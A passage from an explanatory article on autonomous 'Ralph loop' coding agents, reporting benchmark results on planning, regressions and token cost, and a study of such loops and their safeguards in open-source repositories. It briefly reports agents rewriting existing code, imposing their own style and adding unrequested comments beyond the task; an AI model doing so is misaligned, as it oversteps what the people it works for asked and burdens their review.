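The last three are open-source agents. They tended to put nearly everything in one long sequence, which is like making the photo program's help text wait until the duplicate search works. Claude Code and Codex sometimes made the opposite mistake, planning to do tasks at the same time when one depended on the other. Missing a dependency is more harmful in a plain Ralph loop, because an agent that starts with the wrong item may build on code that doesn't exist yet. A plan with unnecessary dependencies still leads to a working order.

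The changes were longer than the reference solutions, even for units that the agents eventually got right. The agents added many comments, imposed their own style and rewrote blocks of existing code. They also wrote fewer tests than the original projects, which averaged 44 per task, so later work had less protection.

The regression rates are misleadingly low for the weakest agents, because an agent can only break a test that has already passed. Mini-swe-agent had few passing tests to break, and Claude Code's higher rate partly reflects how much it had finished.

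The 7.11 percent rate isn't directly comparable to the half a percent that was enough to stall the loop in the earlier convergence example. The example counted items that were broken at the end of a pass, whereas the benchmark counts tests that fail when it copies the files, and the agent may be in the middle of an edit. One bad edit can also break many tests at once. *LoopsBench* confirms that regressions happen in practice, but its rates don't show how soon a Ralph loop would stop making progress.

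The agent software also had a large effect. With GPT-5.4 and restarts in every case, Codex resolved 21 tasks, Claude Code 20, GitHub Copilot 17, OpenHands 11, SWE-agent 10 and mini-swe-agent 8. The best and worst agents differed by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for the best and worst of the four kinds of loop. Someone whose Ralph loop performs badly might therefore gain a lot by changing only the agent.

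The weaker agents didn't use fewer tokens either. Codex averaged 7.94 million tokens per task and mini-swe-agent averaged 8.86 million. When tokens spent on failed tasks are included, Codex used about 42 million tokens per resolved task and mini-swe-agent used about 124 million.

### What repositories reveal about loops

*LoopsBench* measures loops on prepared tasks, while Lulla and colleagues looked for them in real projects. In an August 2026 search of 36,487 actively maintained open-source repositories in ten programming languages, they confirmed autonomous loops in 217.

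The researchers searched for files that start any of eight coding tools on a schedule or after an event, and for patterns in the commit history, such as an agent updating the same notes at regular intervals. They found 256 repositories to inspect more closely. Claude Code suggested whether each one ran an autonomous loop, and one of the researchers checked its suggestions against the records of past runs. He rejected 33 and couldn't decide about six.

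The researchers needed to check the records because a workflow can appear to run an agent without doing so. One project had logged 6,290 runs of a workflow meant to have Gemini sort incoming issues. In every run they checked, the workflow had found nothing to sort and never started the agent.

Most of the confirmed loops only reviewed pull requests, and the search found no file in which a loop kept its progress from one run to the next. The search covered only each project's main branch, so such files may not be rare in Ralph loops. Lulla and colleagues also didn't check a sample of the repositories their search passed over, so they can't estimate how many loops it missed.

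Claude Code's notes on the 256 repositories give a rough picture of the safeguards people use. They list a limit on spending or turns for 101 repositories, a separate check of the work for 76, and a goal or stopping condition for 55. Only 10 had a record of costs. A review that runs once for each pull request needs fewer safeguards than a loop that runs all night, so these figures are a poor guide to how carefully people run Ralph loops.

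The study doesn't measure whether loops improve anything. To test this, Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment with eight conditions. An agent will work on existing programming tasks with or without an explicit goal, and with or without feedback from static analysis. Either a rule that accepts every proposal or a language model that imitates a developer will answer the agent's questions. They will compare how many tasks the agent completes, the quality of its code, and the tokens and computing time it uses.

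They haven't run the experiment yet. It should help show whether goals and automatic feedback are worth their cost. But each run starts from a fresh copy of the project and ends with one set of changes, so the experiment won't test what happens when a new agent starts from the files the previous agent left, which is the part of a Ralph loop that most needs testing.
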